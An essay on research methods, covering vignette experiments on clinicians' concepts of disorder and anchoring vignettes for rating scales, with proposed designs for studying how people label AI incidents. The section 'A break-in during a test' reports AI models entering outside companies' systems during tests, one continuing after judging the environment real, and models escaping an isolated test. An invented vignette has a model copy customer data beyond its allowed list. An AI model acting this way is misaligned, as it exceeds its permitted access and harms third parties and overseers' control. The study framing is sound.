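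In 2002 Jerome Wakefield and two colleagues published an experiment that tested which of these rules matched clinicians' own judgments. Wakefield holds that a mental disorder is a harm caused by an internal mechanism failing to perform its natural function, so he expected clinicians to agree with the text. The participants were 62 psychology students and 55 social work students. All had taken a course on DSM-IV diagnosis, and they averaged about four years of clinical experience.

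Each participant read about Carlos, 12, and Judy, 13. Carlos bullies his classmates, starts fights, plays truant and has used a baseball bat in a schoolyard fight. Judy lies, shoplifts, plays truant, stays out late, and has broken into a car and run away from home. Some participants read only this. Others also read a paragraph that explained the behaviour by a hostile environment. In this version, Carlos joined a gang because his neighbourhood was dangerous, and the gang would have punished him for staying out of the fight, while Judy was avoiding a relative who threatened to abuse her. An alternative paragraph gave internal dysfunction as the cause. In Carlos's case, his aggression was out of proportion to any threat, he turned it on his own gang as well as others, and it continued when he spent several months somewhere calmer.

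The researchers asked whether, in the participant's own view, the youth had a mental disorder. The table shows how many agreed.

| Version | Carlos | Judy |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms only | 38.5% | 54.3% |
| Hostile environment | 2.9% | 13.2% |
| Internal dysfunction | 95.2% | 90.6% |

If a share *p* of participants agree, the chance that two randomly chosen participants give different answers is about 2*p*(1 − *p*). For Carlos, this is 47 per cent with symptoms only, 6 per cent with the hostile environment and 9 per cent with internal dysfunction. For Judy, the figures are 50, 23 and 17 per cent. Much of the disagreement about the unexplained cases therefore seems to have come from different guesses about the cause. The experiment can't show this for any one person, because nobody judged the same youth both with and without an explanation.

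The participants' answers to two other questions help to rule out simpler accounts of what they meant by "disorder". In every version, at least 88.6 per cent thought that the youth needed professional help, so they didn't use "disorder" just to mean a problem that needs treatment. They also didn't use it to mean a problem that will last, since almost half of those who read about Carlos's dangerous neighbourhood expected his behaviour to continue into adulthood, but only 2.9 per cent thought he had a disorder. A study of AI labels could likewise ask separately whether an incident calls for action and whether the model is unsafe.

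### What 20 people per group can miss

Wakefield and his colleagues found no significant difference between the psychology and social work students on any of the six vignettes. This is weak evidence that the two professions share a concept of disorder, because each vignette had three versions and only about 20 students from each profession read each version.

If 13 of 20 psychology students and 6 of 20 social work students had thought that Carlos had a disorder when they read only his symptoms, the 35-point gap would not have been statistically significant. A chi-squared test with the usual correction for small samples gives a *p*-value of about 0.057, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. With groups of this size, the true gap would have to be nearly 50 points, such as 26 per cent against 74 per cent, for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result.

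The null result is more informative where nearly everyone agreed. Only about one person in 35 said that Carlos had a disorder in the hostile environment, so the two professions must have answered almost identically. But differences in causal belief should matter most when the text gives no cause, and a sample this small could easily have missed a large gap between the professions in that case. There was also no visible disagreement between the professions that stating a cause could have resolved. The experiment shows that individuals' answers converged, which is weaker evidence about whether two groups share a concept.

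### Other changes that came with the cause

Carlos's behaviour was not exactly the same in every version. Participants who read the paragraph on internal dysfunction were given a suggested cause, but they also learned that he attacked people indiscriminately and went on doing so in a calmer place. Wakefield and his colleagues deliberately made the versions markedly different, and acknowledged that they did not know which details had produced the effect.

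This matters because people with different concepts could have agreed about every version that gave an explanation. One clinician may think of a disorder as a broken internal mechanism, and another as any behaviour that persists after circumstances improve. Both would say that Carlos has a disorder in the internal-dysfunction version but not in the version where he is only protecting himself. But they might disagree about a boy who moves to a safe town and keeps fighting because he has learned that fighting earns respect. Similarly, Lilienfeld and Marino (1999), in *Essentialism Revisited*, argue that people could produce all the results of Wakefield's earlier concept experiments by comparing each case with typical examples of disorder.

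All three versions also described serious trouble at school or with other people. The participants may have agreed that the cause matters but disagreed about how much harm a disorder requires. An experiment that varies only the cause can't detect that disagreement.

### Clinicians with twenty years' experience

Several studies used similar vignettes with other professionals. Wakefield, Kirk and colleagues (1999), in *Disorder attribution and clinical judgment in the assessment of adolescent antisocial behavior*, used them with 250 social work students. Hsieh and Kirk (2003), in *The effect of social context on psychiatrists' judgments of adolescent antisocial behavior*, gave each of 483 American psychiatrists one of three versions of a vignette. The context affected whether the psychiatrists judged the same behaviour to be a disorder, as well as their views of its cause, its likely course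 and which treatments would help.

*Treating the Child or Syndrome* (2017) describes a larger postal survey of 1,540 psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers, which appears to include those same psychiatrists. The two papers therefore should not be counted as independent confirmations. The clinicians surveyed had worked in mental health for an average of 21.7 years. More than 90 per cent judged that the boy had a disorder when the text suggested internal dysfunction, compared with about 70 per cent when it gave only symptoms and about a third when it presented him as reacting to gang violence at school.

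Describing a hostile environment changed the majority's answer but did not make the clinicians agree more. By the calculation used for Carlos, two randomly chosen clinicians would disagree about 42 per cent of the time with symptoms only and 44 per cent of the time with the hostile environment. The students had agreed more in both versions that gave a cause. This difference may not be due to experience, since the survey described the boy and his school differently. Still, the result shows that stating a cause can greatly change which labels people choose without reducing their disagreement.

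Some of the remaining disagreement was between professions. Pottick, Kirk and colleagues analyzed the judgments of 1,401 experienced clinicians and found that context best predicted whether a clinician judged that a disorder was present. But psychiatrists were more likely to judge that there was a disorder than psychologists, and psychologists more likely than social workers, even though the vignettes pointed to a cause. The student experiment would probably have detected only the largest differences of this kind.

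This suggests, but does not establish, that the professions differ in more than their causal beliefs. Clinicians with a psychoanalytic or psychodynamic approach, which emphasises unconscious conflict, were also more likely to judge that there was a disorder, particularly when the text suggested a normal reaction to a harsh environment. Such a clinician might read about the gangs and still suspect that something else was wrong with the boy. She would then disagree with her colleagues about the cause even though they had all read the same one, and they may still share a concept of disorder.

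Clinicians were also more likely to judge that a White boy had a disorder than a Black or Hispanic boy with the same history. They may have assumed different causes or applied a different standard, and we can't tell which from the vignettes. Vignettes about AI have a similar problem if they name a well-known company, because participants' opinions of the company can affect their answers. Researchers can invent a company to avoid this effect, or assign different company names at random to measure it.

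The survey also shows that people who agree on a label can disagree about what to do. About 84 per cent of clinicians thought medication would be at least somewhat effective when the text suggested internal dysfunction, but only 13 per cent did when it suggested an environmental cause. *Treating the Child or Syndrome* repeated the analysis with only the clinicians who had judged that the boy had a disorder, and the context still affected their opinion of 12 of the 14 treatments. Similarly, two evaluators could both call an AI model unsafe, while one wants to retrain it and the other wants to disconnect it from the internet.

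### A smaller change in wording

De Block, Dewitte and Hens (2023), in *Causes or Cures*, changed little more than a clause between vignettes, compared with a whole paragraph in the clinicians' vignettes, and found a much smaller effect. Their 1,377 participants, most of whom had no medical training, read about Jada, a six-year-old who has had trouble paying attention since she was very little and is easily frightened by new situations. In most versions, a doctor says that one of three things is highly predictive of this kind of behaviour: a gene, an accident Jada had as a baby, or bullying at school. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far they considered her problem a disorder.

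The average rating was 4.70 for the gene, 4.36 for the accident and 4.31 for the bullying. Ratings for the gene were significantly higher than for each of the other causes in the statistical sense, but the differences were small. If the ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person who read about the gene would give a higher rating than one who read about the bullying only about 58 per cent of the time. Ratings also varied a good deal among people who read about the same cause, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for each cause.

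One explanation is that people care less about causes than the studies of conduct disorder suggest. Another is that the participants didn't believe the cause the doctor gave. Jada's problems began when she was very little, so bullying at school seems an unlikely cause. De Block and colleagues asked participants how plausible they found the cause but left the analysis out of the paper. They also suggest that people may already think of attention problems as genetic, whatever cause a vignette gives.

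The vignettes about Jada also varied where the problem came from, while those about Carlos varied what was wrong with him now. An accident in infancy is an external cause, but it can leave a child with an internal dysfunction by damaging her brain. Abuse can also damage the mechanisms that control a child's moods or impulses. Similarly, a mistake in choosing an AI model's training data is an external cause, but it can leave the model with a lasting tendency to ignore instructions. If a vignette mentions only the mistake, some readers will assume the model is sound and others will assume it is damaged.

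The treatment also affected the ratings, which averaged 4.60 when the doctor prescribed a daily pill and 4.31 when she prescribed a well-structured environment. Participants may have taken the pill as a clue to what was wrong with Jada. An AI vignette that ends with the company retraining its model would give a similar clue, so every version should end with the same response from the company.

### A break-in during a test

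In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the models' instructions stated they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. *Anthropic AI Breaches 3 Firms in Cyber Test* (ANI, 2026) reports that Anthropic presented the events as operational failures, not alignment failures.

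The faulty setup does not explain everything the models did. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that one model continued after concluding that it was probably in a real environment. Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations* adds that another model stopped once it recognised that it had reached a real system. Anthropic found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, but Horne's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) notes that the company also conceded that Claude's behaviour fell short of ideal. Two readers could accept all these facts and still disagree about how much of the cause lay in the models.

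Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached another company's systems. OpenAI's models found their own way out, while Anthropic's had a connection by mistake. The incidents also differed in the developer involved, the damage and the press coverage, so comparing how people labelled them would not isolate the effect of the cause. A vignette experiment can keep those other details the same and vary only the cause.

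Here is an invented case. A company is testing a new AI model on a practice network and gives it a list of the computers it may enter. During the test, the model enters a computer that belongs to a furniture firm with no part in the exercise, and copies the addresses of 300 customers. The next morning the company deletes the copy, tells the firm and suspends its tests. Nobody else has seen the addresses. Each participant then reads one of four endings:

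- **No stated cause.** A few sentences describe the furniture firm's history, so that this version is as long as the others.
- **Trained disposition.** The list was correct and did not include the firm. Training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks even when it ignored such lists. Outside investigators repeated the test 20 times with a correct list, and the model ignored it 17 times.
- **Faulty setup.** A technician had put the firm on the list by mistake. Outside investigators repeated the test 20 times with a correct list, and the model kept to it every time.
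- **Both.** A technician had put the firm on the list by mistake. But the model's written reasoning identified the firm as probably real and outside the exercise, and the model copied the addresses anyway.

Some participants judge whether the model was unsafe, whether the deployment was unsafe, and whether the incident harmed the furniture firm. The test counts as a deployment because the company was using the model for a particular purpose under particular conditions. Other participants answer only "Was this unsafe?" Researchers can then compare the two groups to see whether a disagreement disappears when people know what they are judging.

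The next table shows the results we should expect under different explanations for why developers and the public might disagree. It omits the version with both causes, which is mainly useful for showing how people weigh one cause against the other.

| Explanation of the disagreement | No stated cause | Trained disposition | Faulty setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared concept, different causal beliefs | The groups split on "unsafe model" | Both mostly answer yes | Both mostly answer no |
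| Different concepts of an unsafe model | The groups may split | Both may answer yes | One group answers no, while the other answers yes because the model did enter the firm's computer |
| Shared concept, different thresholds | The stricter group answers yes more often | The gap may close because the case is extreme | The stricter group may still answer yes more often |
| "Unsafe" applied to different things | The groups split on the single question | Both may answer yes to the single question | The groups split on the single question but agree about the model and the deployment separately |
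| Different concepts of harm | The groups split on harm | The same split on harm | The same split on harm |
| Disbelief in the stated cause | The groups split on "unsafe model" | The gap closes only among people who believe the explanation | The gap closes only among people who believe the explanation |

If the groups still differ in the faulty-setup version, researchers have to work out whether they have different concepts, apply different thresholds or don't believe the vignette. Asking participants what they believe can reveal disbelief, and correcting for how people use the scale can help identify differences in thresholds.

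The furniture firm suffers the same loss in every version, so changing the cause should not change people's answers about whether the incident harmed it. If more people say the firm was harmed in the version where the model ignored a correct list, they may be using "harm" partly to condemn the model or the company, as Hanna suspects people do with wrongful acts.

People could also give the same answer in the trained-disposition version while meaning different things by "unsafe", as they could with Carlos. Some may call a model unsafe because it is likely to do damage again, and others because it disregarded a limit. A different ending could distinguish the two groups. In it, the model ignores a correct list in this one test and follows it in the next 200. The first group should be much less worried by this model than by the one that ignored the list 17 times out of 20, but the second may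 still call it unsafe.

This experiment would need far more people than the study of Carlos and Judy. Suppose that 40 per cent of developers and 60 per cent of the public call the model unsafe when no cause is stated, but only 25 and 35 per cent do so after reading about the faulty setup, so the gap halves from 20 points to 10. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change, researchers would need about 700 people from each group for each version. They could easily recruit that many members of the public but would struggle to find as many professional evaluators. Finding no significant difference in a small sample of evaluators should not count as agreement. The researchers should decide beforehand what gap is small enough to count as agreement, perhaps 5 points, and check that their margin of error excludes anything larger.

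Researchers could use fewer participants by asking each person twice, once before giving the cause and once after, which would also show who changed their mind. But people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, or change it because they think the new information must be there for a reason. Giving the cause at the start to a randomly chosen half of the participants would show how much asking twice affects the result.

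### Neat cases and loaded words

Real incidents are more ambiguous than vignettes. *Treating the Child or Syndrome* acknowledges that its vignettes described relatively clear cases, whereas an actual clinical case contains ambiguities, contradictory evidence and several causal pathways. People who agree about a model that ignored a correct list 17 times might not agree after reading fifty pages of logs in which engineers offer three explanations. The version with both causes reduces this problem a little. Researchers could also vary the strength of the evidence, with the model ignoring the list in 2, 8 or 17 of the repeated tests, and use several incidents so that the result doesn't depend on the furniture firm example.

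Researchers have a good reason to keep vignettes simple. To find out whether the cause affects a label, they have to separate it from everything that usually accompanies it. This supports using vignettes to test what people mean, but it is a poor reason to treat the percentages as forecasts of how people would label future incidents.

The wording can also suggest an answer. "Misconfiguration" sounds like an accident, while "rogue" implies that the model is to blame. Participants may notice that the researcher is trying to excuse Carlos and give the answer she seems to want. The AI vignette therefore describes what happened when investigators repeated the test and lets participants decide what kind of fault it was. The researchers could ask both developers and critics of AI companies to edit the text until neither group thinks it favours the other. They could also write several wordings of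 each cause. If "a technician made a mistake" produces a very different result from "the company failed to check its list", participants are responding to more than the location of the fault.

The most serious problem for AI vignettes is that participants may not believe the stated cause, because the first account of an incident often comes from a company with an interest in how people see it. A member of the public who reads that a developer blames a technician may decide that the developer is protecting its model. Outside investigators are more credible, though not to everyone. To test whether the source changes the label, researchers can attribute the same finding to the developer in one version and to a government laboratory in another.

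The experiments should also include *manipulation checks*, questions that test whether the text changed what participants believe. After choosing their labels, participants could estimate how many times out of 100 the model would enter an outside system if the list were correct. They could also divide 100 points between the model's training and the test's setup as causes of the incident. Separately, they should report what cause the text gave. Someone who remembers the technician's mistake but still expects 60 break-ins out of 100 has understood the explanation but rejected it.

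Simply discarding everyone who fails a check would be a mistake. If more members of the public than developers disbelieve the faulty-setup version, the members of the public who remain may be unusually trusting, and their agreement with developers would be little evidence about the rest of the public. Researchers should first compare all the participants they assigned to each version, then examine how far participants' beliefs account for the difference in labels. *Treating the Child or Syndrome* cites earlier work in which Hsieh did something similar for conduct disorder and found that social context affected clinicians' judgments partly by changing what they thought had caused the behaviour.

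Even that kind of analysis can get the direction of causation wrong. A clinician may decide that Carlos has a disorder and then look for something inside him to explain it, and someone who has just called a model unsafe may blame its training to justify the answer. Asking half of the participants about the cause before they choose a label would help, although the question might draw their attention to the cause. Varying the results of the repeated tests would provide stronger evidence. If people's estimates of future break-ins and their use of "unsafe" both rise as the model ignores the list more often, the labels can't explain the whole pattern.

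## Anchoring vignettes and differences in threshold

A developer and an outside evaluator may accept the same account of an AI incident and expect the same consequences, yet one calls the danger "moderate" and the other "severe". They may disagree about how bad it is, or they may agree on that but have different thresholds for calling a danger "severe". OpenAI defines a written threshold for its "High" grade, but raters choosing between "moderate" and "severe" usually have to set their own.

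Survey researchers have the same problem when they ask people about their health. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people in Kerala live longer than people in any other Indian state but also report the most illness. Americans report even more. The paper's solution is to have respondents rate short descriptions of several invented people, called *anchoring vignettes*, on the same scale they use for themselves. Because everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in the ratings should show differences in how people use the scale.

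### China and Mexico

King and colleagues tested the method on political efficacy, meaning how much say people have in what their government does. In 2002 they surveyed 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. Respondents chose from five answers, ranging from "no say at all" to "unlimited say", first for themselves and then for five people who lacked clean drinking water. Alison, who ranks highest in political efficacy, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and looks likely to win. Jane, who ranks in the middle, thinks that voting for the opposition is futile. Moses, who ranks lowest, can't vote, believes that nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.

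The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted their ruling party out of office. After the correction, the Mexicans had more. Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of Moses. The Chinese respondents' original answers were more positive because they needed less influence to say they had "a little" or "some".

King and colleagues had no independent measure of political influence, so they judged the correction by what they already knew about the two countries. Their study of eyesight in China and Slovakia is a better test because some respondents also read an eye chart. The chart showed clearly worse eyesight among the Chinese respondents. A standard analysis of self-ratings showed almost no difference between the countries, but the corrected ratings matched the chart. Eyesight is an easier case than harm, though,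 because people probably understand "recognising a face across the road" in much the same way.

### Turning a rating into a position

The simplest correction replaces a person's rating with its position among her own ratings of the fixed cases. Suppose there are J fixed cases, ordered from mildest to worst, and she rates them z₁, z₂ and so on up to z_J. If y is her rating of the case in question, its position C is:

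- 1 if y < z₁
- 2 if y = z₁
- 3 if z₁ < y < z₂
- and so on, up to 2J + 1 if y > z_J

An even number means the case got the same rating as one of the fixed cases. An odd number means it falls between two of them, or is milder than the mildest or worse than the worst.

This invented example uses three fixed replies from a companion chatbot to a bereaved man. The *mild* reply says he can write again tomorrow and suggests he also ring a friend. The *middling* reply asks him to write every night and mentions nobody else. The *grave* reply tells him that his friends will never understand him and that he should talk only to the chatbot. The contested case is the reply telling the widower that he need not ring anyone tonight and can write at any hour.

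Nadia is a developer, and Tom, Ingrid and Samir are outside evaluators. They rate how harmful each reply is likely to be on a scale of 1 ("not at all"), 2 ("slightly"), 3 ("moderately"), 4 ("severely") and 5 ("extremely"). With three fixed replies, the positions run from 1 to 7.

| Rater | Mild | Middling | Grave | Contested reply | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
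| Tom | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Ingrid | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Samir | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Nadia calls the contested reply moderately harmful and Tom calls it severely harmful, but both place it between the middling and grave replies. Tom rates everything one point higher than Nadia does, so the correction removes their disagreement. They may still argue about what the company should do with "severely harmful" replies.

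Ingrid also calls the contested reply severely harmful, but she rates the three fixed replies exactly as Nadia does, so the correction doesn't remove their disagreement. Unlike Nadia, Ingrid thinks the contested reply is as bad as telling the widower to talk only to the chatbot. She may expect him to lose touch with his sister for good, or she may count the sister's loss as well as his. Telling both raters what happened to him, as in experiments that vary the cause, would help separate these explanations.

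Samir and Nadia both chose "moderately" for the contested reply, so ordinary agreement statistics would count their ratings as a match. But Samir places that reply below the middling one, and Nadia places it above.

The fixed cases have to be close to the contested one in severity. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, points out that a vignette about someone who can run 500 miles in a day is no use for measuring mobility. Similarly, asking Nadia to rate a reply that helped someone make a nerve agent would tell us little about where she puts the reply to the widower. The scale also needs enough steps for people to place a reply between two others, which they couldn't do with only "safe" and "unsafe".

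The guide recommends that people give their own rating first and see the vignettes later, in a mixed order, so they aren't tempted to put one vignette in each category. *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* argues for showing the vignettes first, because they help explain what the question means. A company that wants consistent labels could reasonably follow that advice. A researcher who wants to know what raters already mean by "severely harmful" should ask about the contested reply first, since the vignettes might teach them a new standard.

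### Estimating the thresholds

A random error in one rating can change a person's position. On another day, Ingrid might have called the contested reply moderately harmful and matched Nadia exactly. King and colleagues therefore also provide a statistical model that allows for random error.

King and colleagues' model extends the *ordered probit*, a standard way of analysing ordered answers. The ordinary version places severity on a continuous scale, with cut-points, the same for everyone, where "slightly" becomes "moderately" and "moderately" becomes "severely". Each person perceives a case's true severity with some random error, and her answer depends on which cut-points her perception falls between. King and colleagues let the cut-points vary with people's country, age, sex and education, and estimate them using the vignette ratings.

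For the political survey, the ordinary model put the Chinese respondents 0.67 units above comparable Mexicans, where one unit is the standard deviation of the random error in how people perceive their own say. The model with varying cut-points put them 0.36 units below. It also estimated that the Chinese respondents switched from "no say at all" to "little say" about 1.06 units lower on the scale than the Mexicans did.

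Researchers can show the vignettes to a random part of the sample, estimate the cut-points from those answers, and apply them to similar people in the rest. This could be useful with professional evaluators, who have little time for long surveys. But the model corrects only for differences associated with traits the researchers have measured. If two evaluators match on those traits, such as age, training and employer, the model assigns them the same cut-points even if one is much stricter. The simple recoding can correct for this because it compares each person's rating with their own ratings of the vignettes.

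### Two assumptions and their tests

Both versions of the correction depend on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that a person uses the scale the same way for the fixed cases as for the case in question. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone perceives each fixed case at the same level on the same single scale, apart from random error.

*Anchoring Vignettes* explains why response consistency matters by describing the correction as a subtraction. A person's rating of herself combines her actual level with her habits in using the scale. Her ratings of the vignettes show those habits, so researchers can subtract them. If her habits differ somewhat when she rates herself, some bias will remain, but the guide argues that there will normally be less than before because the same person gave both sets of ratings.

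Response consistency can fail badly enough to produce an implausible result. Grol-Prokopczyk (2014), in *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies*, reports that older adults in a Wisconsin survey rated the health of people in vignettes as worse than younger adults did. They had apparently ignored an instruction to imagine people of their own age and applied the standards they would use for someone younger. After the vignette ratings were used to correct self-ratings, health seemed not to decline with age. In her own survey of 1,765 Americans, making the characters' ages more prominent appeared to reduce the problem.

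Raters of AI outputs have an advantage here because they judge only chatbot replies, never themselves. But Nadia might be more lenient towards her own company's reply than towards fixed replies from a rival. Researchers can guard against this by hiding which company's chatbot wrote each reply.

Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, formally tested both assumptions among people aged 50 and over at eight sites in Africa and Asia. Participants rated their own mobility, memory and ability to learn, along with vignettes about each (9,375 people rated the mobility vignettes and 8,788 rated those about memory and learning). Average ratings of the vignettes almost always followed the expected order of severity, but vignette equivalence failed across the sites in every test. It sometimes held within individual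 sites, as it did for mobility in Ghana, Kenya, South Africa and India.

These failures may be less serious than they sound, at least for mobility. A sample of that size can reveal very small differences, and a graph of the perceived severity of the mobility vignettes at each site showed little variation. The results still show that checking whether average ratings are in the right order is a weak test, because two groups can agree that one case is worse than another but disagree about how much worse.

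To test response consistency, Hirve and colleagues used independent measures of people's health at three sites: walking speed, grip strength, and tests of memory and verbal fluency. They found that people applied different thresholds to themselves than to the vignettes. The test involved only a few hundred people and assumed that the measurements captured everything relevant about a person's mobility or memory. Someone who walks four metres quickly may still have good reason to say that she has trouble getting around. Hirve and colleagues describe earlier results from Europe and the United States as mixed, while Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, say that studies often violate the assumptions.

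Adding detail to a vignette can make one assumption more likely to hold and the other less likely. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* explains that patients need detailed descriptions to understand a case in the same way, but the details can make the person described seem unlike them, so they may judge that person by a different standard. This problem should matter less for AI outputs. If Nadia and Tom need to know that the man has a sister nearby, researchers can add that detail to all four cases.

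### Same position, different concepts

A difference in concept would violate the assumption of vignette equivalence. Grol-Prokopczyk gives the example of an obese man in a health vignette. People in a poor country may consider him healthy because he has clearly had enough to eat, while people in a rich country may think of diabetes. The correction would wrongly treat this as a difference in how the two groups use words such as "good", and adjust their ratings of their own health to match. She explains that researchers can't avoid this by letting both people's thresholds and their perceptions of the vignettes vary, because the same ratings would then fit many combinations of the two.

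Even so, a failure of vignette equivalence would not prove that people have different concepts. King and colleagues considered a vignette about someone who can run 20 kilometres. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa who tried out the question thought anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar or mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only five kilometres. They may have had the same concept of health as the researchers but a different belief about people who run that far.

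The opposite mistake, taking a difference in meaning for a difference in threshold, is harder to notice. Nadia and Tom could have given the ratings in the table while meaning different things by "harmful", just as raters with a perfect alpha can. Nadia might count only injury and distress, while Tom also counts the loss of other people's company. Because a man who cuts off his friends is likely to become both isolated and unhappy, they could still put all four replies in the same order and seem to differ only in threshold.

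The method can therefore separate a difference in threshold from a difference in judgement if people understand the fixed cases alike, but it can't by itself establish that they share a concept. King and colleagues acknowledge that no procedure will make people's answers comparable if a variable means completely different things in different cultures.

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, a paper by Google researchers, takes another approach to the scale problem, designed for AI safety ratings. It distinguishes how severe a violation seems to a rater from the number she gives it, and it doesn't assume that raters share a scale. It compares her scores with yes-or-no labels from trained raters or from the rest of the crowd. As her scores rise, the proportion of items that the others call unsafe should rise too, and she should usually score those items higher than the ones they call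 safe. If neither is true, she probably perceives severity differently from them. But, like a low alpha, this would not distinguish someone like Lena from someone like Omar.

### When raters tie or reverse the fixed cases

The recoding can give a range of positions instead of a single one when a person rates the fixed cases equally or in the wrong order. *anchors*, Wand, King and Lau's guide to software for the method, lists all 13 possible arrangements of two fixed ratings and one contested rating. Nine give a single position and four give a range. If Nadia had given both the mild and middling replies a 2, her rating of 3 for the contested reply would still have put it in position 5. If she had also given the contested reply a 2, its position could have been anything from 2 to 4.

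Reversed ratings can lose even more information. If someone rates the mild reply 1, the middling one 4, the grave one 2 and the contested one 3, they have rated the contested reply worse than the grave one but better than the middling one. Its position could be anything from 3 to 7. In *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes*, a study of refugees, about 30 per cent of the data had vignettes rated out of order. Discarding these ratings would be risky, because the people who order the cases differently may be the ones who have a different concept.

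A rater may give two replies the same rating because she thinks they are equally harmful, because the scale has too few steps to express a small difference, or because she has stopped paying attention. In a survey on political freedom that Wand and colleagues use as an example, 233 of 3,500 respondents gave all six vignettes the same rating.

Two vignettes in the same survey describe Kay and Michael. Kay often criticises the government in newspapers and sees little reason to expect reprisals. Michael knows that people frown on criticism, but doesn't believe the government would punish him and makes his views known regardless of who is listening. The researchers expected people to rate Kay as freer. Only 24 per cent did, while 32 per cent rated Michael as freer and 44 per cent rated them the same. Random error alone would be unlikely to produce this result, because if people saw Kay as freer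 but sometimes made mistakes, more of them should still have rated her above Michael than below him.

Wand and colleagues comment that reasonable people might disagree about such cases, because some respondents may care more about having a newspaper to write to and others about being able to speak openly. When they swapped Kay with Michael, along with another neighbouring pair, the number of respondents whose ratings fitted the order rose from 773 to 1,246. The new order fits better, but the vignettes still involve two different aspects of freedom.

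King and colleagues advise researchers to check whether reversals are related to any measured characteristic of the respondents. If 12 of 100 developers and 11 of 100 evaluators reverse two fixed replies of similar severity, and most of them put the replies in the expected order a week later, the reversals are probably errors. If 10 of the developers and 60 of the evaluators reverse the same pair, and do so again a week later, the two groups are probably judging the replies by different standards or expecting different consequences.

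The survey itself can also create differences between groups. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15-year-old students about why they tied or reversed vignettes. The reasons included their familiarity with the format, how they processed information and how they interpreted the content. Professional evaluators have more practice with rating tasks than the public, so researchers should ask people to explain a reversal before treating it as evidence that they understand the concept differently.

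Researchers should also state the consequences of each reply in the vignettes. Suppose one reply leaves a man contented but cut off from his friends for a year, while another upsets him for a week and then leads him to ring his sister. If Nadia and Tom still rank these replies in opposite orders, they aren't disagreeing about what will happen. They may have different concepts of harm, or they may both count isolation and distress as harms but weight them differently. To find out which, researchers could vary only how long the man is contented but isolated, from a month to ten years. If Nadia's harm ratings rise slowly, she counts isolation as a harm but gives it little weight. If she answers "not at all" every time, she probably doesn't count it as a harm.

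## Eliciting concepts from what people say and how they label

If Nadia never counts isolation as a harm, however long it lasts, we still don't know what she does count. The simplest way to find out is to ask her. But people can't always say what they mean by a word, so researchers also try to infer it from how people compare cases and which labels they choose.

### Asking people

An open interview starts with a broad question, such as "What harm could a companion chatbot do?", and the interviewer then follows up on the participant's answers. In a listing task, which is quicker, each person writes down ten examples of harm, or ten features that harmful replies share, and the researcher counts how many people gave each answer. Both methods can reveal a kind of harm that nobody thought to put on a rating form. But a list mostly records what comes to mind first. A developer who has spent all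 week on malicious code will probably list that before loneliness, and hardly anyone will write that harm has to happen to somebody, because it is too obvious to mention.

A *mental-models interview* maps people's causal beliefs separately from what they would call harm, which neither of the previous methods does. It comes from research on risk communication. Specialists first draw a diagram of how a danger arises and what it leads to. An interviewer asks people to explain the process in their own words, asks follow-up questions about each step they mention without suggesting others, and compares their answers with the diagram. A questionnaire given to a larger sample can then show how common each belief is.

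The interviewer would first ask each person only what the widower will do after the reply, avoiding the words "harm" and "unsafe", much as Chalmers bars a disputed word. Omar's story would differ from the other three. The interviewer would then read each story back and ask which events in it, if any, are harms. Ruth and Piotr would pick the lost calls, and Lena would pick nothing. The rating task grouped Omar, Lena and Piotr together, but these interviews would distinguish them.

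Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025), in *Alignment Games*, suggest finding such differences by comparing examples. In their example, someone asks for a poster to be made more appealing to a five-year-old, imagining bold shapes and less text, but gets brightly coloured cartoons. Comparing two versions of the poster reveals the misunderstanding sooner than defining "appealing" would. Their framework also distinguishes leaving out a consideration from giving it low priority, which is the difference between Lena and Piotr. The proposal is theoretical, and they have not tested it on judgments of harm.

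### What raters wrote about 1,000 images

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, studied the optional comments that raters left while labelling AI-generated images. The 637 raters saw about 50 images each and left 5,372 comments. They scored each image for harm to themselves and to others, and said whether it was biased, sexually explicit or violent. The raters appear to have taken part in the same project that Rastogi and colleagues analysed.

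In many comments, raters raised issues that the form had no category for. They described fear and anger, including fear at images they did not consider harmful. They complained about distorted faces and pictures that didn't match the prompt. They also worried about people who would see an image without knowing the prompt.

The prompt for one image described red paint over a sleeping man, and 28 raters gave violence as a reason for finding the image harmful. One comment reads, "Without the explanations people will think its blood stains." This is a prediction about other viewers. Someone who expected those viewers to see the prompt beside the image could have the same concept of harm and still call the image harmless.

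Another rater pointed out that a child hanging from a rail or roof could fall and be injured. That would be harm to the child in the picture rather than to people who see it. Raters who differ on this may be judging different things. Filters differ in a similar way, since some flag any story that depicts self-harm and others flag only stories that encourage it.

The complaints about distorted faces are harder to interpret. A rater may think that an ugly image does people a little harm, or she may have used the harm scale to report a bad picture because the form had no other place for it. Adding a question about image quality would help distinguish these explanations. If her harm ratings then fell, she had probably been using "harmful" as a general complaint.

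Wang and colleagues conclude that fixed categories miss important parts of raters' reasoning. The raters' comments support this, but they are poor evidence of how common each consideration is. A third of the raters left no comments, and about one in seven (90 raters) left more than 20 each, which made up at least 35 per cent of all comments.

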